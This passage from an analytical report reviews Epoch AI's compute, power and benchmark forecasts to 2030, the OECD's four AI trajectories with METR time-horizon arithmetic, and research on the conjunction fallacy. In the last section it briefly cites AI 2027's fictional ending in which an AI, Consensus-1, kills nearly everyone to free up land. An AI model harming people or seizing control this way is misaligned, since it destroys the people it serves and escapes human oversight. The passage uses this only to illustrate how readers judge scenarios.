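A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave a higher figure, about 10 GW, for a run half as large. The main reason seems to be that Epoch's staff by then thought training runs had settled at around two months, because a company that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Without the factor of three for longer runs, the calculation becomes 27 × 2,500 / 8, or about 8,400 MW, which is close to the newer figure. The power limit is therefore less strict than it looks, since a company that can't find 10 GW could train for six months on a third of that if it accepts the risk of finishing with an outdated model.

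Epoch AI's other estimates are similar. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection of 9 GW for the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030. A white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's summary of that paper, *Power demands of frontier AI training*, gives an estimate of only 5 GW for all AI data centres in the United States at the time.

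### Five trends

Power is one of five inputs that Epoch AI extends to 2030:

| Input | Growth per year | Value in 2030 | Main possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | 10^29 FLOP for the largest run | Companies stop paying for larger runs |
| Investment | 2 to 3 times (training costs) | $200 billion for the largest cluster of chips | Models stop improving enough to attract money |
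| Data | 2.7 times | As much as all public human text, 10^14 to 10^15 tokens | Synthetic data and video can't replace text |
| Hardware | 2.3 times (installed AI chips) | 600 million H100-equivalents | Factories can't make enough advanced chips |
| Energy | 2.1 times (power for the largest run) | About 10 GW | Suppliers can't connect enough power in time |

Between the two studies, Epoch AI became less worried about data. Its 2024 estimate excluded synthetic data, which AI generates for other AI to learn from, because the evidence was thin. Companies then began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

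The other four trends depend on investment. AI companies' revenue has been growing two- to threefold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that if that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the investment. In its economic model, if AI doubled output on a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely, GDP would rise by 1–2%. The reasoning is partly circular, though, because investors fund AI companies in the expectation of better models, which can't be built without that funding. This can continue for years, but it means the five trends are not independent reasons for confidence. If investors lost faith in 2027, compute, chips and power would all fall below trend.

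The growth rates also affect how many companies could train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run took about 2.5% of the world's stock of AI chips in 2025 and concludes that runs have room to grow. But training compute is growing faster than the stock, so this share roughly doubles each year and would reach 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030. Epoch AI's totals imply a much smaller share. In 2024 it estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which is about 3% of the 600 million it expects in 2030, or somewhat more if the run is short. Only one company could train such a model if it took 80% of the stock, but at 3% several could, and a regulator would have to watch all of them.

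The estimate of AI's total electricity use has a similar problem. Epoch AI's headline figure for 2030 is 1.2% of world demand, but a worked example in the same report gives 2.4%. In the example, AI uses 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles its use every year to reach 640 in 2030. But seven doublings give 1,280, which is nearly 5% of the demand that Epoch AI projects. At the 1.6-fold annual growth given elsewhere in the report, AI would use about 1%. An energy ministry should plan for the whole range from 1% to 5%.

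### The inputs in 2026

The trends in money and chips have held so far. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of newer findings, shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI projects that training compute will grow four- to fivefold a year, so to keep up, companies would have to combine sites, train for longer or use their chips more efficiently. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI's output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *AI in 2030* assumes that serving customers won't take chips away from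 training, and a long shortage would make that assumption less plausible. The forecast concerns the largest training run, which none of these figures measures directly.

### From compute to abilities

Epoch AI's case for moving from inputs to abilities is that once models begin to make progress on a task, more compute usually brings more progress. Yet its forecasts don't use its compute figures. For each test, Epoch AI kept only the scores of models that were plausibly the best when they came out. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to them by date:

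score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the date at which the score passes 50%, and *k* sets how fast it rises. On this curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by the same factor every month. Going from 50% to 75% triples the ratio, and so does going from 75% to 90%, so both steps take the same time. The formula does not include compute, so a reader who expects compute to grow more slowly can't use the formula to work out how much later AI would solve each test.

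For software, the curves showed AI solving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests, in 2026. AI would solve RE-Bench, the research-engineering test that AI 2027's forecasters also used, in 2027, and could solve FrontierMath as early as that year. Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, and help mathematicians turn a sketch of an argument into a formal proof.

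Progress in molecular biology will be slower. Epoch AI expected AI to solve tests of predicting how a small molecule fits a protein within a few years, and open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, with wide uncertainty. Predicting whether any two proteins interact will probably take longer, because the data come from expensive experiments. Even good predictions won't benefit patients quickly, because a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval. Most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were therefore probably in trials in 2025.

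For weather forecasting, Epoch AI gives a timeline of milestones instead of a curve. AI can already beat conventional forecasts of variables such as temperature and wind by 10–30%, and one system produces a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while leading older methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expects the next gains to come from more data and from better estimates of the probability of rare events such as hurricanes. Those gains depend partly on who pays for sensors and who shares the measurements.

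Epoch AI does not predict when AI will be able to do any mental task as well as a skilled person. Some tasks, such as building a new database from loose requirements, have no good test, and on others AI had made no progress to extrapolate from. Epoch AI was also unsure whether more compute would make models reliable or able to solve hard problems using very long documents. Progress could be faster than the curves show if researchers find better algorithms, or if AI automates AI research, as in AI 2027. Epoch AI finds rapid automation of AI research "difficult to rule out" but leaves it out of the baseline. The 90% bands around the curves reflect how well each curve fits past scores, and Epoch AI warns that the real uncertainty is larger.

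### Ten to twenty per cent

To estimate what rising test scores mean for real work, Epoch AI uses programmers as a model for other researchers. It cites randomised trials that measured a productivity gain of 10–20% among software engineers who used Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from late 2023. It also cites a review of seven studies. Six found that AI raised speed or output by 20–70%. The seventh found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%, and Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says this study arguably used the most thorough method. Epoch AI acknowledges considerable uncertainty in this evidence, but uses the figure from the Copilot trials as its starting point. It then assumes that scientists will get similar assistants, that AI may help them less than it helps programmers, and that models will have several more years to improve. It therefore predicts that AI will make researchers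 at least 10–20% more productive in work that doesn't involve experiments.

The 10–20% gain was measured in programmers, and applying it to other researchers is a judgement. The gain could be larger, because the trials tested tools that are now very old, or smaller, as the seventh study suggests. The figure also covers only part of a scientist's job. If a biologist spends half her time on experiments and AI makes her 20% more productive in the other half, she finishes the same work in about 92% of the time, an overall gain of 9%. A science ministry should therefore not expect 20% more discoveries for the same budget.

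### How the curves have fared

AI solved FrontierMath sooner than Epoch AI expected. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest section, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Correct answers can be marked wrong when the answer key has errors, so some early scores may have been too low. But most of the improvement must be real, because even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and AI had solved all of them, the 5% score would have risen only to 47%.

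*The future of AI*, Epoch AI's list of its forecasting work, reports that in April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, driven by reasoning models. A curve fit mostly to scores from before an acceleration will predict that AI reaches a given score later than it actually does.

FrontierMath is also easier to grade than mathematical research. Its answers are numbers or simple expressions, and Epoch AI had warned that a model might reach some of them by brute force. Mathematicians quoted by Epoch AI expected that an AI able to solve such problems would check calculations and test conjectures while people chose the direction of research. The early date is therefore good evidence of AI's skill at hard, well-defined problems, but weaker evidence of how much mathematicians' work has changed.

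The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is harder to judge. The best score was around 70% when Epoch AI made its forecast. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported in February 2026 that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If progress continued at that pace along an S-shaped curve, AI would not reach 95% until spring 2028.

OpenAI then examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that fixed every bug properly might score only about 84%. By that standard, the best models had almost solved the test by February, roughly as Epoch AI predicted. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, so a score well above 84% could partly reflect memorization.

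Epoch AI had missed the scale of these faults. In an earlier review, it put the test's error rate at 5–10% and called this "relatively low". It now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. According to the same page, Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to read files and run commands in February 2026, and their scores rose significantly. This is another weakness of the curves, because a trend line through such scores can rise when the tools improve, even if the models don't.

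The automatic tests also accept fixes that a project would not want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the software projects reviewed fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The changes are also small. The human solutions in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. Finding faults in these tests takes a lot of skilled labour. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of a later coding test, five engineers reviewed each suspect problem.

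Policymakers can use these curves to estimate when a test will stop being informative, but they need other evidence, such as the maintainers' reviews, to judge when companies can hand the work over to AI.

### A future without politics

Epoch AI says it has "not examined the risks" of the future it describes. It names several in a single paragraph, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous agents, lost jobs and political tension over chips and electricity. It takes no position on how AI should be regulated, and mentions governments mainly as bodies that might approve a power station or slow a trend. Its extrapolation doesn't include the theft of a model, a union strike, or a town voting against a data centre that would use as much electricity as a large city.

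These omissions matter because politics can change the trends. Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its projected path, but gives no probability for it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a company with plenty of money, chips and power can still stop training, and Epoch AI's five inputs can't be used to predict when that might happen.

Leaving out politics also has advantages. Readers can reject one growth rate in *AI in 2030* and keep the rest, but if they doubt one event in AI 2027, they may doubt everything that follows from it. People who think AI is a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence can both use the same estimate of a training run's power needs. That estimate is also more useful to grid planners than a scenario about a rogue model, because they have to decide years in advance where to build transmission lines.

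Officials who work on misuse can start from the capabilities in Epoch AI's tables, but have to consider for themselves who might abuse them. The institute lists steady improvement on hacking challenges as a sign of progress in software engineering, and expects AI to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030. A model that can help a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment might also help someone who is trying to grow a dangerous virus. A biosecurity agency could treat 2030 as its deadline for deciding who gets access to such a model and, given how early AI beat the FrontierMath benchmark, aim to decide well before then.

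## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

Epoch AI extended its trends along a single path, but governments also have to plan for the possibility that progress departs from that path. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They wrote this working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, but the views in it are their own and not those of the OECD or its member governments.

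The OECD published the paper in February 2026, using evidence available up to October 2025. Its analysis therefore predates the break-ins and training pauses of 2026 and METR's expansion of its set of tasks.

### Nine interviews and no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed nine experts chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and used standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces that drive a technology. They also extrapolated trends, mainly to make the scenarios concrete. The interviewees included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two prominent researchers who warn about the risks of AI, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University. None of the nine was an economist or worked for a leading AI company, although all four paths depend partly on whether investors keep funding AI. A larger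 OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

The authors asked experts what the best AI systems would do reliably in 2030 and where they would still fail. The answers matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. Some experts also thought that AI could equal or surpass people by 2030, some thought a stall was plausible, and some doubted that AI would match people even in the coming decades. The authors concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios and declined to give probabilities.

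The experts' expectations favour the middle two of the four trajectories, but the OECD reports this in the fourth chapter and leaves it out of the executive summary. A minister who reads only the summary might well assume that all four are equally likely.

### What the evidence looked like in 2025

The case for a stall or a slowdown rested partly on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers, preferred neither to an updated GPT-4o, even though OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million tokens of output for it, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, and it could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success, compared with two-minute tasks for GPT-4o. Some of the experts suggested that most users don't ask questions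 hard enough to notice such gains.

Another reason to expect a slowdown was that the compute used to train models to reason might soon grow more slowly. Companies had been increasing it tenfold a year from a small base, but Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it would catch up with total training compute in 2026 and could then grow only about fourfold a year.

The case for acceleration rested on AI's help with AI research, but the evidence from trials was mixed. The OECD cites one set of trials in which programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster, and the METR trial, in which AI slowed developers down.

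The OECD also allows for more than one cause of each path. Progress might stall because making models bigger no longer improves them, or because investors leave, the public turns against AI or governments restrict it. A government would need to know which cause applied, because a technical stall could last until somebody has a new idea, whereas a stall caused by a law could end as soon as parliament repealed it. By then, companies might have bought many more chips.

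### A month's work in 2030

In "progress continues", the five years to 2030 bring as much change as the five before them. By mid-2030 an AI system can carry out a software project that would take a person about a month. It works faster than the person and very reliably, if all the work is digital. People set the goal and the limits, and the AI deals with the others involved on its own.

The AI still can't learn continuously as people do, but it can learn on the job to some extent because it works with a very large amount of text at once, looks up key facts in a database and is automatically retrained at regular intervals. AI-guided robots do some complex work outside factories and warehouses, even around people, though AI is still notably worse at solving problems in these settings than on a computer.

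The description resembles a machine's specification, with no companies, crimes, elections or job losses. *AI 2027* shows who steals a model and how a committee votes, while Hobbs and colleagues leave readers to work out the consequences. A labour ministry could begin with the month-long project and ask which workers now earn their living from such projects, and who would be liable if the AI made a bad agreement with a supplier.

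Each scenario has a historical comparison. The comparison for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison for a slowdown is the discovery of antibiotics, which was fast from the 1940s to the 1960s and slower afterwards. Moore's law illustrates continued progress, and acceleration is illustrated by the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020.

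The aircraft comparison is the most useful for policy. Airlines carried far more passengers after aircraft speeds stopped rising, and in the stall scenario people likewise keep adopting existing AI, so a stall would not be a reason for governments to stop preparing.

### Nine abilities and eight variants

The OECD also scores each scenario on its AI Capability Indicators, which are still a trial version. These rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. "Metacognition" here means judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know.

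| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if it slows | 2030 if it continues | 2030 if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
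| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An education or transport ministry can use the row that concerns it, which a single date for "AGI" doesn't allow. But the scale is so coarse that a model can improve a good deal without moving up a level. The starting scores also describe AI in late 2024, before its gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, even though the stall scenario is supposed to preserve the abilities of 2025.

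The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "forgetful AI", progress continues except in memory, and weak memory also holds back social skills and problem solving. In "digital-only AI", robots stay at their 2024 level. Two variants of the fastest path are speculative. In one, physical skills reach human level, which the authors call AGI. In the other, mental abilities exceed human level, which they call superintelligence.

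AI has indeed developed unevenly in 2026, but none of the variants covers its combination of strengths and weaknesses. Models have improved at tasks a computer can check, but in METR's November tests they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Companies find it hard to train models for work in which success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a new research direction.

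The nearest variant is "AI as a narrow tool", in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but can't stay on track through a long task. It is a variant of the stall scenario, though, and coding has advanced far beyond a stall. The list of variants isn't presented as complete, so an official could add the missing one by taking the scores for continued progress and leaving metacognition at 2 or 3.

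### The scenarios in the Safety Report

The four scenarios reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published on 3 February, the same day as the OECD paper. Bengio chaired the report and more than 100 experts contributed, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

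It reprinted the scenarios in shortened form and gave three of them labels. AI in 2030 would be comparable to a useful assistant if progress slows, an expert collaborator if it continues, and a human-level remote worker if it accelerates. It left out the variants, the indicator scores and the table of task lengths, the parts readers could most easily check against events.

The OECD paper and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are not independent support for each other. Members of the report's writing team contributed to the paper, and Bengio was one of its nine interviewees. The OECD describes the paper as a contribution to the report's safety assessment.

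The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little agreement among experts about which path is most likely. In a pilot study it cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These estimates are the closest either publication comes to a probability for the fastest path, but AI could progress that quickly and still fall short of human level in 2030.

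The same chapter gives inconsistent figures for the growth of training compute by 2030. The figure is up to 125-fold in the summary, but about 3,000-fold in the main text if the trend holds. At the chapter's assumed rate of fivefold growth a year, the first figure equals three years of growth and the second about five.

The OECD paper says governments should avoid both underestimating new abilities and overreacting to advances that have no practical use, and it calls planning for several scenarios "essential". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeated the range of outcomes in *International AI safety report 2026*, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins listed all four scenarios for its clients. Officials and lawyers evidently found the scenarios easy to repeat, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a plan because of them.

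### Four rules for one curve

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues chart the scenarios as curves for AI's time horizon in software, using METR's 80% horizon. The latest model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and stops. If progress continues, it doubles every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if progress accelerates, each takes 10% less time.

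June 2030 is 58 months after August 2025. At a steady seven months, that allows 58/7, or about 8.3, doublings:

26 minutes × 2^8.29 ≈ 8,100 minutes, or 135 hours.

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer, *n* doublings take 7 × (1.3^*n* − 1)/0.3 months. Setting this equal to 58 gives *n* ≈ 4.76, so the horizon is

26 minutes × 2^4.76 ≈ 700 minutes, or about 12 hours.

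For the accelerating path, *n* doublings take 7 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 months, which gives 16.7 doublings by June 2030. (This is the same kind of curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used for AI 2027, and here it becomes infinite in June 2031.) The same formulas give the horizon on the way:

| Path | April 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
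| Slows | 57 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Continues | 57 minutes | 4.7 hours | 15 hours | 135 hours |
| Accelerates | 58 minutes | 6.9 hours | 50 hours | about 47,000 hours |

The paths barely differ in the first year. Even in August 2027, the accelerating horizon is only two and a half times the slowing one, and METR's measurements could easily be wrong by that much. An official who relies on the curves to tell which scenario has come true may have to wait until 2028, when less than two years remain.

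The scenario descriptions themselves give longer tasks, because there the authors switch to 50% success. Those figures for software are 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month. (In one sentence the authors put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 217 minutes, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes, since their table has the correct 137.)

The authors repeated the calculation for six other kinds of task and found that what counts as slow progress differs greatly between them. AI's horizon for using a computer, such as operating ordinary programs, was 1.8 minutes but was doubling every four months, so it still grows a hundredfold, to three hours, in the slowing scenario. The horizon for self-driving cars was doubling every 20 months, and even in the accelerating scenario they can drive for only about a day without human help.

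For PhD-level science questions, AI's horizon passes one month even if progress slows. It is hard to imagine an exam question that takes an expert a month, so that figure probably has no practical meaning.

### Ten per cent, or thirty, or three

The accelerating path assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

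They don't give the horizon that would mark its arrival, but all of the dates fit a level about twenty doublings above GPT-5. At 3%, for example, twenty doublings take

7 × (1 − 0.97^20)/0.03 ≈ 106 months,

which ends in June 2034. The table compares this with the time AI would need to reach one month, the longest task that the authors plot.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon reaches one month | Twenty doublings above GPT-5 | OECD authors' date |
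|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | summer 2027 | summer 2027 | 2027 |
| 10% | July 2029 | autumn 2030 | about 2030 |
| 3% | January 2031 | June 2034 | 2034 |
| 0% | November 2031 | April 2037 | 2037 |

Twenty doublings turn 26 minutes into about 454,000 hours, more than 200 years of full-time work. The chart stops at one month because its authors think the measure breaks down beyond that, but their dates for the fastest scenario seem to depend on a horizon about a million times GPT-5's and more than 600 times that limit.

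The middle column is a better guide for planning. Under the same four assumptions, the dates for month-long tasks span a little more than four years, compared with almost ten for the full scenario. An agency can also describe and test a month-long task.

### A month without sleep

The one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, or 730.5 hours, which counts every hour of an average month. METR times people while they work on a task, so a month should mean a month of work, about 167 hours or 10,000 minutes.

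The paper's limit is therefore 4.4 times too high for a working month, a difference of 2.1 doublings. On the continuing path, AI reaches month-long tasks in August 2030 if a month counts only working hours, and in November 2031 if it counts every hour.

The figures in days have the same problem. The 24 days given for software in the continuing scenario are 24-hour days, so they total 576 hours, which is 72 eight-hour working days or about three and a half months of full-time work. A labour ministry that read them as working days would underestimate the length of the tasks AI can do in that scenario by a factor of three. The written description, in which AI does projects that take a person roughly a month, fits better with the 135 hours from the stricter 80% curve.

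### The curves against 2026

In spring 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reported it as more than three hours.) All four OECD curves give between 52 and 58 minutes for April, so the model's horizon was more than three times the fastest curve's value. The accelerating path reaches that level in February 2027, and the continuing path about two months later.

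The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also underestimated the pace of AI progress. It used the same seven-month trend to project that AI would complete software projects lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028, but METR measured a three-hour horizon within a few months of the report's publication.

Part of the gap arises because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. The OECD's starting point came from the old set and Mythos Preview's result from the new one. The new set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by as much, the curves should start at 40 minutes and would reach about an hour and a half in April. Mythos Preview's result would still be twice that.

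The choice of a seven-month doubling time, the average since 2019, explains more. At the 89 days that METR estimated for models since 2024, 26 minutes would grow to almost three hours by April 2026 without any acceleration. Mythos Preview therefore does not prove that AI is on the accelerating path, because it also fits a steady trend with a shorter doubling time.

The "progress continues" trajectory depends on which recent rate is assumed to continue, so it is a less neutral baseline than it sounds. A steady doubling every four months would give about 10,000 hours, or five years of work, in June 2030, while the authors' rate gives 135 hours.

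Later results also suggest faster progress than the OECD's continuing path. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that refers to 50% success, the OECD's continuing path would not reach the same level until January 2028. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by the time of the report.

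The stall scenario has matched events least well so far. Its 50% horizon for software in 2030 is four hours, but METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. The OECD paper also mentions that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A government should plan for that possibility, but assume that progress stops at the abilities of 2026 or 2027 rather than those of 2025.

METR's investigation of Anthropic gives more direct evidence of acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. On the OECD's accelerating path, progress in October 2026 would be about 1.25 times as fast as at the start, and would not reach 1.9 times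 until spring 2028.

However, horizons and Anthropic's index measure different things, and the evidence comes from one company. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

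AI performance looks much less impressive on real work. Naam estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks, also at 80% success. That is below the 26 minutes at which the OECD's curves begin, although the two figures come from different kinds of task.

Which path AI seems to be on therefore depends on the kind of work. An agency planning for cyberattacks should give more weight to progress on tasks a computer can check, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has succeeded. It should prepare for progress at least as fast as in the OECD's accelerating path. A ministry planning for unemployment should give more weight to results from real workplaces, where the slowing path may still be the better guide.

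## What reading a scenario does to judgement

People who read a scenario judge how likely it is even when it comes without a probability, as the OECD's trajectories do. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and found that a detailed story tends to make its outcome seem more likely than it should. They have also found, less consistently, that reading several contrasting stories can make people less sure of the future they expected.

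### More detail, higher odds

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. If A is the theft of an AI model and B is an arms-control treaty, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every future with both a theft and a treaty is also a future with a treaty. People often judge the combination to be more likely anyway. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

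In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional 31-year-old woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

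Statistical training made the error less common. When students rated each statement on a scale, 82% of undergraduates made it, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Doctors' knowledge of medicine did not prevent it. On average, 91% of the time, they judged a patient more likely to have an unlikely symptom together with a typical one than to have the unlikely symptom at all.

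The wording can't fully explain the error, although some psychologists think it misleads people, who may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a betting game that didn't mention probability. Students could win $25 if a sequence of colours they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another with an extra colour at the front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer one.

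The experiment closest to AI scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break, more than three times as high. The difference was smaller in a question about oil, where forecasters gave a 30% fall in American consumption a probability of 0.22%, and a dramatic rise in prices together with that fall 0.36%.

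Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People who read a scenario are in the same position, because they see the outcome only as part of a chain of events. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this high figure raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. A reader of AI 2027 might ask how a committee would vote with a rival two months behind, decide that it would probably vote to carry on, and forget to ask how likely that situation was to arise.

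Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation. They ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same killing done to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive rules out killings for any other reason, so adding it can only lower the probability. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone to free up land. That motive makes the ending easier to believe, although the ending with that specific motive is less likely than the same ending for any reason.

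### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

A reader could agree with every step and still be wrong to expect the story. Longer stories fare much worse:

| Chance of each step | All ten steps happen | All twenty steps happen |
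|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The probability given to each step in a scenario has to be conditional on the earlier steps. A treaty between America and China might have a 5% chance in general but a 60% chance after an AI disaster that hurt both countries. If the scenario already includes the disaster, multiplying by 5% instead of 60% makes it look twelve times less likely than it is.

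Critics can also take the arithmetic too far, because an outcome may be much likelier than any one story about it. Suppose that the ten-step story goes wrong somewhere, but that there is still a 30% chance of reaching the same ending by another route. The probability of the ending is then

0.107 + 0.893 × 0.30 ≈ 0.375,

or about three and a half times the probability of the story. An official who multiplied out the steps in AI 2027 and got a tiny number would have good reason to doubt its plot, but not to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI.

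Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to underestimate events that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. If an AI company's safety plan has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A story in which the plan works would still sound convincing, because each step is likely to succeed, and any single story of failure would sound unlikely.

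Tversky and Kahneman (1983) thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but that they could be "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities. One partial remedy is to ask for counts instead of probabilities, which makes it easier to see that one group contains another. For example, an official could imagine 100 futures and ask first in how many a whistleblower leaks a safety memo, then in how many of those the company carries on anyway.

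### Imagining a winner

Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

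Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined result, but this had no further effect. He concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind easily, whether or not anyone has worked out its causes. If he is right, the vivid scenes in AI 2027 would be more persuasive than its research supplements.

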